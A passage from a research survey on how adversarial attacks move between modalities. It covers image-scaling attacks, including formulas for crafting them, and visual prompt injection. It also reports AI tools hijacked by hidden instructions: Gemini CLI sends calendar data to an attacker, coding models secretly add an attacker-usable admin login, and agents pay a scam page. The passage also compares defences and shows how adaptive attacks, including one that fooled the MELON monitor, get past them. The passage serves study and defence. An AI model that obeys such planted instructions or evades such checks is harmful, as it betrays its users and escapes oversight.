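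Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how each tool extracts and prepares a message (Arntz, 2026, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*). For example, a comment in an e-mail's code can reach an assistant that reads the code, but not one that works from a screenshot.

Some of the differences attackers exploit are much older than AI assistants. Xiao and colleagues compared their image-scaling attack with two 2017 methods, one that tampered with the fonts in PDF files and one that sent voice commands by ultrasound.

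| Where the difference arises | What a person sees or hears | What the machine receives |
|---|---|---|
| Code of a web page or e-mail | The displayed page | Comments and invisible text as well |
| Faint lettering in a picture | A blank picture | Readable words |
| Altered fonts in a PDF file | One text | A different text |
| Ultrasound | Nothing | A spoken command |
| Shrinking a picture | The original picture | A different picture |

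### Why shrinking a picture can change it

Software often shrinks a picture before a model receives it. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies some pixels and ignores the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early paper on attacks that exploit this, gives the example of a 4-by-4-pixel picture reduced to 2 by 2. Only four of the sixteen original pixels affect the result, so an attacker can use the other twelve to show people something different from what the model receives.

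The imbalance grows as the reduction gets larger. If software reduces a picture from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side, it keeps one pixel in four across and one in four down:

256² / 1,024² = 65,536 / 1,048,576 = 1/16

An attacker who controls that sixteenth of the picture controls everything the model sees, while fifteen-sixteenths can remain unchanged.

Other methods blend neighbouring pixels, but many still rely on only a few of them. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) explained the weakness with a general description of scaling. For a single row of pixels, the new pixel p is

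d(p) = Σ w(pβ − u) · s(u)

Here s(u) is the brightness of the original pixel u, β is the reduction ratio and w is a weighting function. The software places a small window over the row at position pβ, adds up the weighted brightness of the pixels inside it, and moves on by β pixels. When the step is wider than the window, the software skips some pixels. Pixels near the edge of the window get little weight.

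In the table's example, software reduces a block of 16 white pixels (brightness 255) to one pixel, and the attacker turns only the pixels that most affect the result black. The table covers software that does no extra smoothing, and its bicubic results use the weights of OpenCV, a common imaging library.

| Method | Pixels turned black | Average brightness of the block | Brightness the model receives |
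|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 239 | 0 |
| Bilinear | 4 | 191 | 0 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 191 | 0 |
| Area | 1 | 239 | 239 |
| Area | 4 | 191 | 191 |

From a normal distance, a person sees roughly the average of a patch's pixels. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the model gets a black patch where the person sees a nearly white one. Area scaling gives every pixel the same weight, so the model also gets a nearly white patch and the attack fails.

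Bicubic scaling uses all 16 pixels but weights them very unequally. The four central pixels have weights of about 0.35 each, totalling 1.41, and the other twelve have weights totalling −0.41. If the attacker brightens only the central four by 40 steps, the block's average brightness rises by 10 steps, but the pixel the model receives brightens by about 56.

To make a whole attack picture, the attacker starts with a source picture S, such as a sheep, and a small target picture T, such as a wolf. The attacker then looks for the smallest change Δ that turns one into the other when the software shrinks it:

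minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The condition means that every pixel of the shrunken picture must be within ε of the matching pixel in the wolf picture. Scaling only multiplies pixel values by fixed weights and adds them up, so standard mathematical software can solve the problem without any information about the model. The classifier receives the sheep picture only after scaling has turned it into a picture of a wolf. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would therefore work even on a network that resisted all adversarial examples.

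The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size. Neither is hard to guess, because developers choose from a few common libraries and several popular classifiers all took pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Sometimes the method doesn't matter. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect use nearest-neighbour scaling whenever the reduction ratio is an odd whole number. With a ratio of 3, for instance, the centre of the window falls exactly on a pixel, so the bilinear and bicubic methods give the neighbouring pixels no weight. An attacker can get such a ratio by choosing the size of the picture.

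### From a mislabelled sheep to a stolen calendar

When *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* appeared in December 2017, its researchers were still working on software to combine the two pictures automatically. Xiao and colleagues had a working program by 2019. One of their sheep images was 672 by 224 pixels. A classifier that needed 224 by 224 shrank the longer side to a third of its length and labelled the result a white wolf. Baidu's commercial service labelled another sheep image a grey wolf with a score of 0.94.

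*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) also used the method to hide poisoned training images. A person checking the data would see a normal photograph, while the model trained on a version containing the backdoor trigger. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* explained image-scaling attacks to security testers after its writer came across Quiring and colleagues' paper while preparing a 2020 conference talk.

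A remedy was also available by then. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that antialiasing, which smooths a picture before shrinking it, completely stopped the attack as the paper defined it and reduced performance by only a couple of percent. Only some of the downscaling methods in popular machine-learning software were vulnerable by default.

Five years later, Trail of Bits found the same weakness in products built around Google's Gemini models. Newer models depend less on a fixed picture size, but the products may still shrink large uploads, partly to save computing. To work out how each product did this, the researchers sent it test pictures of checkerboards, circles and slanted edges, because each scaling method leaves its own pattern of blurring and false colours. They then chose a picture with large dark areas and brightened the pixels that most affected the smaller version.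 When the software shrank the picture, the dark background turned red and black lettering appeared in it.

In the most serious demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, a tool that programmers use by typing commands. The tool was connected to Zapier, a service that links different apps, and its default settings let it use Zapier without asking the user first. Gemini CLI followed the hidden instruction and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The user could not see the instruction because the tool showed no preview of the shrunken picture. Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers, showed the harmless original instead of the shrunken version.

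The attack also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another company's AI agent. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the tests show that these products were vulnerable but not how often the attack would have worked.

The researchers recommend limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives. They consider it a stronger defence than either to limit what untrusted content can trigger. They also advise against searching for the least vulnerable scaling method. This doesn't contradict the 2020 finding on antialiasing. Antialiasing stops a bright picture from turning into a different one, but in the table above, area scaling still leaves a trace of brightness 239 on a white background of 255. A classifier would probably ignore that trace, but Goodside's picture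 suggests that a vision-language model might read it.

### Why the step took six years

The attack on Gemini came six years after Xiao and colleagues' paper, but for about the first four of those years there was little to attack. Tricking a classifier into mistaking a sheep for a wolf gives an attacker only one wrong label. The technique became more useful in the autumn of 2023, when widely available chatbots began to read text in pictures, because attackers could then hide any instruction they wanted. A hidden sentence is also easier to produce than a convincing image of a wolf, because it only has to be legible.

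That leaves almost two years in which attackers could have combined scaling with prompt injection. Part of the reason for the delay is probably that a chatbot that could only reply to users was still a poor target. Goodside's picture produced only an unwanted advertisement, while the attack on Gemini CLI relied as much on the tool's permission to use other apps as on the hidden text.

Attackers could also use faint text, which is easier than a scaling attack because it doesn't require knowing how the product shrinks pictures. A scaling attack is worth the extra work mainly when someone checks the original picture, because the instruction becomes readable only when the product shrinks the picture after the check.

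The attacks required no new mathematics. Trail of Bits used the weakness that Quiring and colleagues had explained in 2020, so a defender who looked in 2023 for other risks in how software shrinks images could have found it in published papers.

### Could the same trick work with sound?

In its December 2025 talk at Black Hat Europe, Trail of Bits named audio transformations as another possible weakness, but the talk's abstract doesn't describe a successful attack on audio. The company had left voice AI to future work in its August post.

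The closest audio equivalent to shrinking a picture is resampling a recording to have fewer samples, or measurements, per second. Quiring and colleagues treat pictures and sound as the same kind of signal, and the same rule applies to both. A recording can represent a tone correctly only if it has at least two samples per cycle. Otherwise the tone turns into a lower one, which is called aliasing.

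Suppose software reduces a recording from 48,000 samples per second to 16,000 by keeping every third one. A tone of 17,000 hertz, too high for many adults to hear, completes slightly more than one cycle between the samples that remain. In the new recording it becomes

17,000 − 16,000 = 1,000 hertz

which anyone can hear. In principle, a speech recogniser could receive words from a recording in which a person hears none.

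Proper resampling software prevents this by first removing everything above 8,000 hertz, as antialiasing does for pictures. The attack would work only on a product that skips this step. Image software skipped it surprisingly often, but there is no comparable evidence for voice assistants.

The ultrasound attack of 2017 is a better-established danger. It worked because assistants such as Apple's Siri and Google Now picked up commands that people in the room could not hear. But those assistants could do fairly little, and the attacker had to play the sound near the device. A command hidden in an audio file that an assistant summarises could reach many more people, and the assistant might have access to their e-mail.

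### Medical scans and code repositories

Later studies tested images that an assistant might handle in real work. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Jan Clusmann, Dyke Ferber and colleagues added instructions to medical images and ran 594 attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. All four models were vulnerable. Even text that a person would probably miss because it was faint or small could make a model give a harmful answer about the image.

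Medical scans are hard to defend because they often contain genuine text, such as a patient's name or a mark for left and right, so a hospital can't simply tell a model to ignore all text in an image. However, the experiment used general-purpose chatbots, and an attacker targeting a hospital would first need a way to alter a patient's scan.

In July 2026 the security company DeepKeep announced InkJect, an attack in which the user never handles the picture that carries the instructions. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes how the attacker puts the picture in a public code repository. When a developer asks an AI model to build something from that repository, the model reads the picture along with the code. In one test, the developer asked for a basic information page. The model also added, without telling the developer, a login system with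 an administrator account that the attacker could use.

DeepKeep hid the instruction in white or nearly white text on a white background, as Goodside had done almost three years earlier. In a second version, it skewed the lettering so that text-recognition software could not read it but the model could, much as spammers had distorted their advertisements in 2006. A company that scans pictures by extracting the text and passing it to an ordinary filter would miss both versions.

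*Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that both versions worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. DeepKeep says the same models would have refused the instructions as plain text. If so, their training against prompt injection had carried over poorly from text to pictures. But DeepKeep sells protection for AI systems. Davison reports that success rates varied between models, but neither account gives the rates, so on any given model the attack could have worked once in a hundred attempts or every time.

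### What criminals have done

Criminals have mostly used hidden text. The earliest reports concern e-mail and predate the scam advertisement that Unit 42 found in December 2025. In July 2025, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking e-mails. A month later, Apostol's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (2025) described a phishing campaign whose e-mails contained hidden text, possibly instructions meant to mislead the automated security tools that checked them.

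The scam advertisement's page contained 24 attempts to inject instructions, and the attackers had labelled their methods in the code. They used invisible text and several kinds of encoding, and repeated the instruction in different languages. About three-quarters of the pages in Unit 42's data contained only one injected prompt.

Unit 42 also found that 14.2% of the attackers' aims involved destroying data. Google found similar commands in its search of the public web but thought they were unlikely to work, and attributed most of them to site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Google's researchers searched for well-known phrases, a method that misses anything worded differently. Most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. The researchers used Gemini to sort the results and checked the remaining pages by hand.

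The clearest attempts to take money came from two campaigns that Zscaler described in July 2026. In one, hidden text on a fake software documentation page told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and the page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and told agents to rank the fake site above every other source.

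Zscaler tested both sites on 26 language models. Two versions of Llama and two of Gemini made the payment. The agent had no spending limit, which made the test harder than many real settings. The fake DeBank site fooled GPT-5.4 when it appeared alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it appeared alone. It did not fool any model that also had the real site's address.

There is no sign that any AI agent fell for the payment page outside these tests. The attackers' wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small amount requested. Even a matching payment would not have shown that an AI agent sent it, because human visitors saw the same payment options. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspected that the attackers had asked for so little to avoid fraud alerts and stay within AI agents' spending limits.

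The number of reports also overstates the number of attackers. Zscaler linked the payment page to ten code repositories that pointed to similar sites. One of those sites, which tries to make agents buy running shoes, was among Unit 42's examples in March, so the two companies may have been looking partly at the same attacker's work.

According to Mascellino, the phishing e-mail that Barracuda described in October came from a public-sector address and looked like internal mail, which helped it get past filters. A password-protected attachment was meant for the human recipient. If the recipient ignored it, hidden text could make an AI assistant describe the message as urgent in its summary of the inbox. Barracuda also described an invoice with a hidden request to change a supplier's payment details, and a job application containing an instruction for screening software to rate the candidate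 10 out of 10. Barracuda did not say how common any of these were, or report that an assistant had followed the instructions.

None of these reports describes a criminal using a scaled picture, faint lettering in an image file or a hidden sound. The nearest case is the scam advertisement, where the attackers drew the text as a picture inside the browser in one of the 24 attempts. Software that reads text in pictures could have read it, but the attackers also included the same message as ordinary hidden text.

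This is weak evidence that such attacks don't exist. Google searched the text of web pages, so it could not have found an instruction inside a photograph, and Barracuda's four common hiding methods all hide text in e-mails. Nobody has published a search of pictures or recordings on a similar scale. Criminals may also have had no reason to use them so far, since hidden text takes almost no effort to write and fooled some of the models Zscaler tested.

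## Whether defences carry over as attacks do, 2018–2026

Researchers have also adapted three image defences to language models: training on attacks, voting over noisy copies of an input, and filtering or cleaning the input. The methods carried over fairly easily, but mostly without the guarantees or measured gains that had made them worth copying.

### Nine image defences and the one that held up best

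Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine image defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences withstood white-box attackers. Seven worked mainly by spoiling the attacker's gradients, which hides a weakness without removing it. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

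Some of these defences cleaned the image with a step that has no usable gradient. The researchers ran that step but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. A cleaned image is almost the same as the original, so this gradient was accurate enough to guide an attack. Other defences altered the image at random before the model classified it, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

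Four of the broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs when the attacker could change each colour value by about 8 steps out of 256. Under the same limit, a method called adversarial training kept 47%. (An ordinary network classifies about 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly.) Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

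For each training image x with correct label y, the developer searches for the change δ within the limit ε that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to classify the altered image correctly. The developer repeats the search as the model changes, so the model always trains on attacks against its current version. The trained model still misclassifies more than half of the attacked photographs, and it is less robust to changes measured differently from those in its training.

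### Adversarial training without the search

The search inside the training loop takes little compute for images but a great deal for text. GCG, a 2023 jailbreak attack, needs about 256,000 queries to produce one string, and a developer would have to repeat that for a huge number of training examples.

One way round this is to change the numbers a model uses internally to represent words, instead of the words themselves. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, changed these numbers, called embeddings, in Llama 2's input. They needed only about nine passes through the model, on average, to make it start complying with a harmful request, and succeeded on every request in their test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list training against such internal changes among the current defences for language models. But chatbot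 users send words, and a model that withstands small changes to its embeddings may still comply with a completely reworded request.

Other developers train their models on attacks they have collected or generated beforehand. Image researchers had already tried this, and their models failed against new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in three language-model defences, whose results are in the table below.

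### A majority vote over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a defence meant to withstand any future attack within stated limits. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and gives the most common answer. The noise is much stronger than the attacker's change and masks it.

For two categories, the answer can't change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

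R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the share of noisy copies that the classifier puts in the winning category, and σ is the strength of the noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If 90% of the copies agree and σ is 0.5, then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

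When an attacker shifts the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same distance, and the proof relies on the new cloud still mostly overlapping the old one. In this example, a change of size 0.5 could reduce the winning share from 90% to 61% at worst, so the answer would stay the same. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier or the attacker's method. In practice, the defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty.

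On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images against changes of size 0.5, and for 37% against changes of size 1. The noise also reduced the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images, to 67% and 57% respectively. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 picture by a single brightness step, which nobody would see, exceeds both limits, with a size of √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.5.

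*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the vote to chatbots. The method makes several copies of a request, randomly changes some characters in each and collects a reply to every copy. It then classifies each reply as harmful or harmless and returns one from the majority group.

GCG's strings are very fragile, so SmoothLLM worked well against them. With more than six altered copies of the request, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to under 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to under 1% on Llama 2. Against PAIR, an attack that writes fluent jailbreaks, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. It also multiplies the number of replies the model must generate, and in one setting it lowered Vicuna's score on a reasoning test from 77.4% to 71.9%. One variant uses the altered copies only to vote on whether the request is safe, and answers the original request if the vote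 is favourable. It avoided such a loss on another test.

SmoothLLM comes with a formula too. If each altered copy has a probability α of breaking the attack, the chance that the vote blocks it with N copies is

P(blocked) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies and α = 0.8, the vote blocks the attack 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3, it blocks the attack only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single altered copy. The vote cannot block an attack that character changes never break.

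To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack fails once a certain number of characters in its added string change. Their guarantee therefore holds only for attacks that are fragile in this way, whereas Cohen and colleagues' holds for every attack below a given size. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, argue that the assumption rarely holds in practice. They replace it with probabilities based on data about real attacks, which makes the guarantee more believable but dependent on which attacks have already been measured.

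Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tried 100 fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play stories, on six open models. A few wrong letters don't change what a story means, so α should be close to zero. The average success rate was 13.3% without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed rewording the copies of the prompt instead of scrambling their letters, partly to keep the answers good. With that method, the rate was 16%.

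These averages depend on only two models, because the other four refused every request even with no defence. On one of them, Phi-4, the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that the defence caused the rise. But Phi-4's rate also fell to 11% with a filter that flagged nothing, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that SmoothLLM did harm, though it is good evidence that it didn't help against these jailbreaks.

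A second text defence, Erase-and-Check, deletes parts of a request and runs a harm detector on each shortened version. Its developers proved that adding a short string to a harmful request can't make the request harder to detect. In October 2023 Schwinn and colleagues got round the defence by replacing the request's harmful words with vague ones and using the added string to steer the model back to the original goal. This didn't contradict the proof, which covered only attacks that leave the harmful request intact.

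### Filters and purifiers

A defender can also try to detect an attack, or clean the input before the model receives it. Image researchers found that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. They then tried purifiers such as DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes how attackers weakened DiffPure by calculating gradients through the entire cleaning process. One such attack cut accuracy by a further 20% on a set of small photographs and 10% on ImageNet.

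Alotaibi and Ahmed's June 2026 survey also covers four related defences for other inputs. Three protect text classifiers by hiding or altering parts of the text and then reconstructing them, and the fourth, CoDefend, cleans images for multimodal chatbots. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published test of any of the four against an attacker who knew the design and calculated gradients through it. The reported gains may be real, but the image defences that failed in 2018 had also looked strong until researchers tested them this way.

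Text filters had an early advantage because gibberish is easy to detect. A perplexity filter measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and nearly 90% of GCG strings score above 1,000, far higher than ordinary writing scores. Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2023 that filters might therefore work better for text than they had for images. But Pratap and colleagues' fluent jailbreaks passed a perplexity filter in all 3,000 checks. Attackers who meet such a filter can switch to ordinary sentences, much as malware senders switched file types when Microsoft blocked macros.

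### Twelve language-model defences, 2025

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues repeated the 2018 exercise on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or a general method such as GCG.

The new attacks were adaptive and had large computing budgets. Each one generated wordings, tested them against the defence, then kept and revised the best. One version used reinforcement learning to teach a language model which wordings succeeded, and another used a language model to rewrite the most promising ones. The researchers also tried gradient-based attacks and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

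| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt chosen by optimisation | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to interrupt its own harmful answers | 100% |
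| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret phrase | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Meta SecAlign had held the success rate of a standard set of prompt injections to 2%. MELON runs the assistant a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the content. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, the content must have caused it. The attack got past this check by finding instructions that told the assistant to ignore them when it was only summarising, so the action appeared only in the first run.

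The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Some attacks also had access to the detector's confidence scores, which an outsider may not get. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human participants succeeded every time, but that figure counts a success by anyone in a large group.

In 2018 adversarial training at least kept about half of the model's accuracy, but none of the 12 defences did comparably well. Testing has also become harder, because gradient attacks expose weak text defences less reliably than weak image defences. A team that fails to break a new text defence may just not have found the right wording. Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies, so the field has relied heavily on a small group of people to check its claims. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, since they are easy to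 add and stop unskilled attackers.

### Does safety training in text protect images and speech?

Most safety training uses text. If it carried over fully, developers would not need to repeat it for each new modality.

*Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the strongest evidence that defences carry over from text to images. The researchers used unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain material. They trained only the language model inside a vision-language model, and used only text. The system became much less likely to give harmful answers to attacks that used images. Adding images to the training data brought almost no further benefit, and the range of harms in the data mattered much more.

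*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) found that unlearning carries over only partly, and better from text to images than from images to text. Text is therefore the better choice for a developer who can train on only one modality. But the study also found that a model that refuses a typed request can still be vulnerable when part of the request is in an image.

The disagreement probably depends partly on how far the input is from ordinary text. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o's audio version about weapons of mass destruction, plain synthetic speech got past its refusals 25% of the time, and adding an echo raised that to 74%. A developer who starts with text training therefore still has to test each modality with both clean and distorted inputs.

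Success on text benchmarks also doesn't show that a defence offers any protection that could carry over to other kinds of input. Circuit Breakers failed completely against Nasr and colleagues' text attacks. They didn't test it against image attacks, so their result doesn't show how well it handles them, but an attacker who can send text doesn't need to use images.

### Filter each input, convert it to text, or limit what it can do

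A company that accepts several kinds of input can build a separate filter for each, to look for signs that exist only in that modality, such as pixel noise or ultrasound. But every new modality needs another filter, and attackers can fool each one separately. Stricter settings also block more legitimate content. Some of the prompt injections that got past the detectors in the 2025 tests looked like routine office instructions, and a filter that blocked them all would block real instructions too.

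The second option is to convert everything to text and check the text. The company maintains only one filter, and improvements to it help with every modality. Conversion is the weak point, as it was when spammers distorted pictures to defeat OCR. FigStep-Pro and InkJect got past text recognition with lettering that the model could still read. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice and can't represent pixel noise. Even a perfect transcript depends on the text filter to catch the attack.

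The third option doesn't require the company to recognise attacks. Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes the steps to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted content but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the steps, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break the rules.

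Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a meeting time in an e-mail and add it to the calendar. The e-mail contains a hidden instruction to forward the calendar to a stranger. The instruction may completely fool the second model, but the plan has no forwarding step and the second model can't add one. This holds whether the attacker hid the instruction in white text, a scaled picture or a sound, so the protection should also cover modalities that nobody has attacked yet.

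The design requires somebody to write the rules, and if they are too strict, users will face constant approval requests and may start approving them without reading. The assistant also struggles with tasks whose steps depend on the content, such as "do whatever this e-mail asks". An attacker can still corrupt the data, for example by giving the wrong meeting time or making a message sound urgent in a summary. The design would probably not easily stop the InkJect attack, since the harm was in the code the user asked the model to write. It does not cover jailbreaks, because in those the user is the attacker.

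CaMeL was not among the 12 defences in the 2025 tests, although five of its researchers also worked on that study.

### Should defenders protect the model or the system?

A position paper by Rando and colleagues argues that a decade of work on image attacks produced little progress even on simple problems, and that the field is now repeating itself on harder ones. Image researchers could agree to define an attack as a change of at most 8 steps out of 255 per colour value that produced a wrong label. But a jailbreak can be any text, and nobody has formally defined a harmful answer. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and that model makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. Companies also update their chatbots without notice, so other teams can't always repeat a result.

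Rando and colleagues accept that newer models resist typical attacks better, but they see hardly any improvement in resistance to the best attack. They recommend that researchers who want to advance the science work on narrow, well-defined problems. They also consider it worthwhile to demonstrate attacks on real products, as long as a paper makes clear which of the two it is doing.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue instead that researchers judge defences too harshly and attacks too leniently, because the tests since 2018 have assumed an attacker with unlimited access to an isolated model. In practice, a model is one part of a system with passwords, logs and staff. All 31 evasion defences in a well-known IBM toolkit either filter the model's inputs or change the model, and none uses the rest of the system.

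Their main example is a published attack on software that detects hospital staff snooping in patient records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, hides an improper record request by making extra ones. Even the more modest version of the attack required knowledge of 30% of a week's record requests, or more than 24,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 of them. Anyone able to see the rest probably works in the IT department and could bypass the detector.

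Eykholt and colleagues also point out that attackers have to probe a model before they can fool it, and that this probing is easy to notice. Companies therefore have good reason to watch for Best-of-N attacks, which send thousands of versions of one request. Monitoring helps much less when attackers build a jailbreak on their own copy of an open model, since the company sees only the finished version, or when they use a prompt injection, since they may never contact the company. Pratap and colleagues note that people who run open models themselves usually have nobody watching for abuse.

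Rando and colleagues agree that layers of protection around a model have kept harmful content from users. They worry that such systems are too complicated and secretive for outsiders to test properly, so a serious flaw could go unnoticed until someone exploits it. This objection is weaker against a design like CaMeL, because the claim that untrusted content can't add an action to the plan is precise, and outsiders can test it without agreeing on what counts as harmful.

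## Forecasting the next move and preparing for it

Most defences, unlike CaMeL, target particular attacks. Their developers have to guess which technique will turn up next, in what kind of input, and how soon.

### Past moves and who saw them coming

| Technique | Old carrier | New carrier | Years between | Predicted in print? | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising spam | E-mail text | Pictures | About 3, from first example to mass use | Partly: users discussed reading text in images from 2002 | Word filters, then cheap software for varying images |
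| Advertising spam | Pictures | PDF files | Under 1 | None known | Image filters and bans on attached images |
| Data poisoning | Spam | Images | 9 | None known | Image models trained by contractors or downloaded |
| Adversarial examples | Images | Speech | 4 | None known | A loss that suited whole phrases |
| Malware delivery | Office macros | Disk images and shortcuts | About 2, from published method to mass use | Yes, for disk images, in 2020 | Microsoft's announcement of the macro block |
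| Gradient jailbreaks | Images | Text | About 0.1 | Yes, in June 2023 | A better search method |
| Prompt injection | Text | Images | About 1 | None known | Chatbots that could read pictures |
| Image scaling | Pictures for classifiers | Pictures for AI assistants | 6 | None known for this use | Assistants that read pictures and use other apps |

An overlooked forecast could easily exist for any row marked "none known".

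The two clearest predictions came from people already close to the answer. Outflank described the disk-image method when criminals had already begun using it, and two of the researchers who made the 2023 conjecture helped confirm it a month later.

Timing and format were harder to predict. Fumera and colleagues didn't expect distorted spam images so soon, and Proofpoint first guessed the wrong replacement for macros. The IronPort manager's July 2006 forecast was the best timed, but it was about a wave that had already started.

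A researcher can often find out by experiment whether a technique works on a new kind of input, because that depends on the machine. When criminals will use it depends on what they could earn from it and whether they have an easier method. Goodside's picture worked in October 2023, yet three years later reports of criminal prompt injection still mostly describe hidden text.

The table can't show how good forecasters are, because it covers only moves that happened, along with any earlier predictions of them. If researchers had made a hundred such predictions and only two had come true, the table would look the same. A fair record would start from the predictions, including those that failed.

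### The gradient attacks that criminals apparently skipped

Criminal use of gradient-based attacks is the best candidate for an expected move that never happened. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. In a survey of companies and government bodies, almost 90% said they were not equipped to protect their models. Criminals who wanted to use the published techniques would therefore have met little resistance.

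Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics instead. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined phishing pages that had confused a security company's detector. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks.

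The effort an attack takes may explain this. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so a criminal might well have preferred the third-placed team's quicker method. Researchers usually measure an attack's effort in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time.

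Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's multi-layered spam detection. The first layers block mass attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. An attacker with a perfect gradient attack on one of those models would still have to get past the earlier layers.

The researchers concede that they can't prove their claim. A malicious file built with gradients looks like any other file that a detector missed, so its victim may never know how the attacker made it. But in May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) could still cite their finding that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past software that detects network intrusions. (The paper has a stake in this, since it argues against paying for special defences.)

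A 2014 prediction that criminals would evade machine-learning detectors would have been correct, but there is still no confirmed case of them using gradients to do it.

### How well can anyone predict which flaws criminals will use?

Software security has a much better forecasting record, because defenders assign an ID to each publicly reported flaw and many sensors log attacks on these flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses both to estimate the probability that somebody will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

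*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version. For each flaw, the system collects 1,477 facts, such as the software's maker, the flaw's age, how often people mention it on Twitter and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. A machine-learning method then builds a series of decision trees, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. The scores change daily as new information arrives.

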